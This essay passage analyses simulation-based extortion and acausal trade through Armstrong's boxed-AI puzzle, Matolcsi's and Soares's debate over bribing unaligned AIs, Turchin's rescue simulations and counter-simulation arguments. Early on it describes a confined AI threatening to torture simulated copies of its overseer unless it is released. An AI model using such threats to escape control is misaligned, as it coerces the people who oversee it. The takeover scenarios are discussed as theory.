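Equal weighting assumes that the copies are conscious, that nothing in their experience reveals that they are copies, and that each counts for as much as the original. If each of the nine copies counted for a tenth as much, Tom's chance of being the original would be 1/1.9, or about 53%. If weight depends on description length, the number of extra bits needed to locate a simulation inside the world that runs it also matters.

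The uncertainty ends once the experiences differ. If the owner punishes refusal at once, a Tom who refuses and then walks home as usual can conclude he isn't one of the nine. An extorter could prevent this by delaying the punishment, but it would then have to keep simulating New York.

### The AI in a box

Stuart Armstrong described the clearest early case in 2010. An AI is confined to a computer, and a man called Dave decides whether to let it out. The AI tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that the copies will start in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, and that it will torture them only if they refuse to release it. Then it asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the computer.

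Under equal weighting, Dave is almost certainly a copy. One commenter said this made the choice easy, because a Dave inside the box can't let the AI out, and the AI can't torture a Dave outside it. Both reasons are correct, but the commenter overlooked that a copy who refuses gets tortured.

Yudkowsky answered that he always presses the reset button in such situations. An AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would know this, so it would see no point in making the threat. Another commenter replied that the AI could simulate people who resemble him but would let it out. Those people might well suffer, but their existence would hardly make Yudkowsky doubt where he was, because pressing the button shows that he isn't one of them.

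Several commenters also doubted that an AI could learn enough about anyone through a text terminal to simulate them. One compared it to compressing a film into a few hundred bytes. But the boxed AI at least knows that Dave exists, and it can ask him questions and tell him what it wants.

A distant extorter can't do any of this. It can't tell the original Tom about its demand. It can't tell the copies either, because a copy that received a message from another universe would know he was a copy. Tom and his copies all have to guess what the extorter wants.

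### Choosing whom to copy

The extorter also has to decide whom to copy. Picking one living person from a list of everybody on Earth takes about 33 bits of information, but an agent in another universe has no such list and has to work out which planets, histories and people might exist. Each bit it lacks about Tom doubles the number of candidates, so lacking 100 bits leaves 2^100 candidates, or about 10^30. A hundred bits is a small amount of information, about what a computer uses to store a dozen letters of plain text.

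Suppose the extorter can run a trillion copies and spreads them evenly over the candidates, and that there is one original Tom for each such extorter. With equal weighting, Tom's chance of being a copy falls quickly:

| Missing bits | Candidates | Average number of copies of Tom | Chance that Tom is a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | About a billion | Almost 100% |
| 40 | About a trillion | 0.9 | 48% |
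| 60 | About 10^18 | About a millionth | About one in a million |
| 100 | About 10^30 | About 10^−18 | About one in 10^18 |

A bigger computer doesn't help much, because running a thousand times as many copies makes up for only ten missing bits. An AI that arises on a duplicate of Earth and finds the records of that Earth's Tom could start near the top of the table, while one that has to imagine Earth from scratch would start far below the bottom.

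### Paying strangers in other worlds

In the 2024 comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares raised the same problem about trade. David Matolcsi's post proposed that humans who keep control of their AI simulate takeovers and give ten real planets to any simulated AI that spared its humans.

Soares objected that the surviving humans wouldn't know which AIs to pay or what to pay them with. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. If the survivors divide a fixed budget among all the AIs that might exist, each bit of information they lack about those AIs halves the payment each one can expect. Soares guessed that even a civilisation that spent the resources of whole stars on the problem would lack more than 50 bits, and he thought 1,000 was quite plausible. In that case the payments would be worth practically nothing.

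He compared the problem to a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has since filled it. It is far easier to invent an arrangement of the particles that looks right today than to find one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Likewise, the survivors could easily imagine a plausible lost civilisation, but it would probably be one that never existed.

Rarity has a similar effect. According to Soares, if the survivors' victory depended on 75 even-odds quantum coincidences, they would struggle to buy the losers a single star, even with all their matter. Matolcsi thought success was far more likely than that. He also thought Soares was wrong to start counting from the present, since humans whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago could make the payments just as well.

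### Trade that singles nobody out

Matolcsi answered the problem of missing information by arguing that the trade doesn't need to single anyone out. He imagined a universe with only two AIs, one real and one in a simulation run by aliens. One wants paperclips and the other wants corkscrews, and neither can tell which of them is real. An AI that gives up a planet receives ten real ones if it is simulated, but gets nothing in return if it is real. Matolcsi expected both to give one up, even though the aliens had simulated an AI quite unlike the real one.

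He also considered a case where civilisations keep control of their AI in half of all branches, and each one that does so runs two simulations of a takeover. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that knows only this should think it has a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation. It will later learn thousands of details about its world, such as the strength of gravity and the name of its creator. But if it can't tell which details are typical of real worlds, its estimate should stay the same, because the details are no more surprising in a real world than in a simulation.

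The two men agreed to bet $100 on the question, but while they were working out the terms, Soares conceded that his argument was wrong. The simulators could wait for nearby aliens to build an AI and use that as their sample, and AIs that couldn't tell whether they were in a simulation should accept the offer anyway. Another commenter, dxu, still thought that a perfect reasoner could notice that its world was not one that any simulator would have produced. Soares agreed that it would be hard in practice to fool a superintelligence about this. Humans are presumably much easier to fool, so this is less reassuring for them.

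Alexey Turchin, who writes about how future AIs might resurrect the dead, proposed a different way to deal with the missing information. Somebody who tries to resurrect a particular person by generating a random file will almost certainly create the wrong person. But people in other branches are doing the same thing, and some of them will accidentally create the intended person. If they all agree to look after whoever they create, each will be looking after a person whom somebody in another branch was trying to resurrect.

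### Threats that single nobody out

Missing information may protect Tom less than the table suggests if simulators don't need to know whom they are copying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region contains 1,000 original people. Simulators can't tell which of a billion plausible people are the originals, so they simulate 10,000 people drawn at random from the billion. Each original then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being copied. Someone who knew that he matched one of the 1,000 originals would therefore think it very unlikely that he was simulated. But someone who couldn't tell whether he matched one would compare 10,000 simulated people with 1,000 originals, and put his chance of being simulated at ten in eleven.

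Tom can't tell from his memories whether nature would have produced him or whether somebody merely found him plausible enough to simulate. So he can't rule out being a copy by arguing that nobody elsewhere knows enough about him. His chance of being one depends on how many simulated people there are for each original, which nobody knows.

However, simulating people is not enough to threaten them. Egbert wants Tom Carmody to buy some books, and copying random people gives him almost no influence over Tom in particular. An extorter that wants to exist in more worlds has less trouble, because it can target anyone capable of building it. But its targets still have to work out which AI to build without receiving any message. If they might also be copies controlled by one of its rivals, they again have to compare demands whose weights they don't know.

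Matolcsi's AIs had a much easier task. Leaving the humans alone would satisfy any simulator of the kind he had in mind, and his post describes that conduct in detail so that a future AI can read about it.

Soares also distinguished between AIs that care about the universe outside their own experience and AIs that might care about how well their own instances fare. The first kind judges its policy by its effects on that outside universe, and the number of copies matters to it only through the payments. The second kind would be better off if nobody had made the offer, so according to Soares it should treat the offer as a threat and ignore it. The simulators would then have no reason to make the offer.

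Tom's fear of being a copy is of the second kind. If people like him always refuse, an extorter gains nothing by copying them. The extorter's gains already have to justify the resources used for punishment, and copying people uses more. Refusing doesn't stop an agent that copies people for some other reason.

### Doubts on both sides

Even agents that want to trade with each other may be unsure that the other exists. Armstrong later examined this with a simple model of acausal trade, in which each agent is in a separate room and exists with a certain probability. An agent can act only in its own room, where it may sacrifice some of its own aims to advance those of agents in other rooms. The agents never meet and may not know how many rooms there are.

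He found that when a trading network has fewer contributors, the remaining ones also contribute less, because each gets less in return. He called this a double decrease. Suppose an agent that is certain its partner exists contributes 10 units, and each further unit takes steadily more resources to provide than the last. If the partner has a 50% chance of existing, the agent's expected return on each unit halves, so it stops at 5. Half as many partners then contribute half as much each, which leaves a quarter of the trade. With a 10% chance, a hundredth would be left.

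Armstrong's result is about trade, but doubt should weaken threats in a similar way. A target who doubts that an extorter is watching is less inclined to comply, and an extorter that expects less compliance has less reason to run copies of the target.

Some doubt remains even in a Big World because, according to Armstrong, uncertainty about other agents' aims also weakens the trade network. Just as doubt reduces trade more than proportionally, good evidence about distant agents would increase it more than proportionally, and might increase extortion too.

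### Outnumbering the hostile copies

Friendly agents could make copies too. A commenter on Armstrong's puzzle recommended that Dave resolve to have any friendly superintelligence he builds simulate him in the same conversation with the boxed AI, and reward every copy who refuses with a surprise party and a blissful life. The friendly AI could run far more copies than the boxed AI, which has only one computer, because it might have much of a galaxy to compute with. The earlier example had one original and nine copies made by a hostile agent. If a friendly agent adds 990 copies who can't tell themselves apart from the others, the chance that a Tom who refuses will be punished falls from 90% to 0.9%.

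Turchin, in *Back to the Future*, extends this idea to people whose torture has already begun. It works as follows:

1. A person is suffering in a hostile AI's simulation at time t.
2. A benevolent AI elsewhere creates 1,000 copies of the person's *next* moment. They remember the pain, but it has stopped.
3. The person at time t has 1,001 possible next moments, one of them with the hostile AI. By equal weighting, the chance of waking up with the benevolent AI is 99.9%.
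4. The hostile AI continues the torture, and the benevolent AI repeats the process for each new moment.

A version that needs less computation creates only one copy at each step. After ten steps, the person's chance of still being with the hostile AI is one in 1,024. The benevolent AI doesn't know who is suffering, so it generates random files, keeps the ones that describe minds, and relies on similar AIs in other branches to generate the minds it misses.

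The most obvious objection to the rescue plan is that it doesn't stop the torture. Somebody still experiences the next moment in the hostile simulation, exactly as if no rescuer existed. At most, the plan changes what the victim should expect. In an early version, the benevolent AI started by copying the suffering itself, which would have created more of it. Turchin changed this after reviewers objected, but he still lists an increase in total suffering among the risks.

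The plan depends on a theory of personal identity in which a later moment belongs to a person if it contains the right memories, whether or not anything connects it causally to the earlier one. If identity requires physical continuity, the rescued people are merely happy strangers with unhappy memories. But then the extorter's copies of Tom are strangers too, and he has no selfish reason to fear for them. So anyone who is afraid of waking up as a hostile copy has already granted much of what the rescue needs. (Dave is a slightly different case. He may have been a copy all along, so he can worry about where he is without believing that he could jump from one place to another.)

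The plan also requires measure to depend on the number of copies, which Turchin admits isn't simple. Copies in different quantum branches count in proportion to the weight of their branch, and a mind that uses more energy might conceivably count for more than one that uses less. He assumes that a superintelligence would discover what measure depends on and obtain enough of it. He also relies on Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, and notes that under some decision theories, only the overall results of a policy matter, not where a person should expect to be. Even allowing for such doubts, he thinks someone in great pain could give the plan a 10–50% chance of working, which seems generous given how many assumptions must all be true.

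Finally, friendly agents must outnumber hostile ones, or at least use more computing power. Turchin assumes that AIs that want to torture people are very rare, perhaps the result of a misplaced minus sign in a benevolent AI's goals, and that benevolent AIs could have a million times more computing power. His evidence is that most people aren't in agony now. That counts against a universe in which 99% of observers are being tortured. But if simulated copies are rare compared with ordinary people, it doesn't show whether copies made by friendly AIs outnumber those made by hostile ones a million to one or are themselves outnumbered.

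A hostile AI could also run simulations to counter the human ones, as Lucius Bushnaq argued about Matolcsi's proposal in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Suppose humans have a small chance p of keeping control, and would run s simulations if they did. An AI that takes over can reduce the chance that a young AI is in a human simulation to about q by running about s × p/q simulations of its own. For example, if p is 1% and humans would run a million simulations, the AI needs about ten million to bring q down to 0.1%. Because the AI wins far more often, it can spread the computation over many more worlds.

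Turchin's AIs would face the same kind of contest. He argues that hostile AIs would struggle to cooperate, since they may be hostile for different reasons. But he concedes that one of them could spend all the resources of an observable universe on torturing a single person chosen at random, and might succeed because the benevolent AIs couldn't guess which person they needed to simulate more often than it did. He calls the result an "acausal war", which the benevolent AIs could lose.

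To win, the benevolent AIs might need nearly all the matter within reach, which they could otherwise use to create new happy people. A small mistake could also produce the suffering the plan is meant to cure. For both reasons, Turchin advises against building the plan into any AI. He would leave the decision to a superintelligence that had already proved benevolent.
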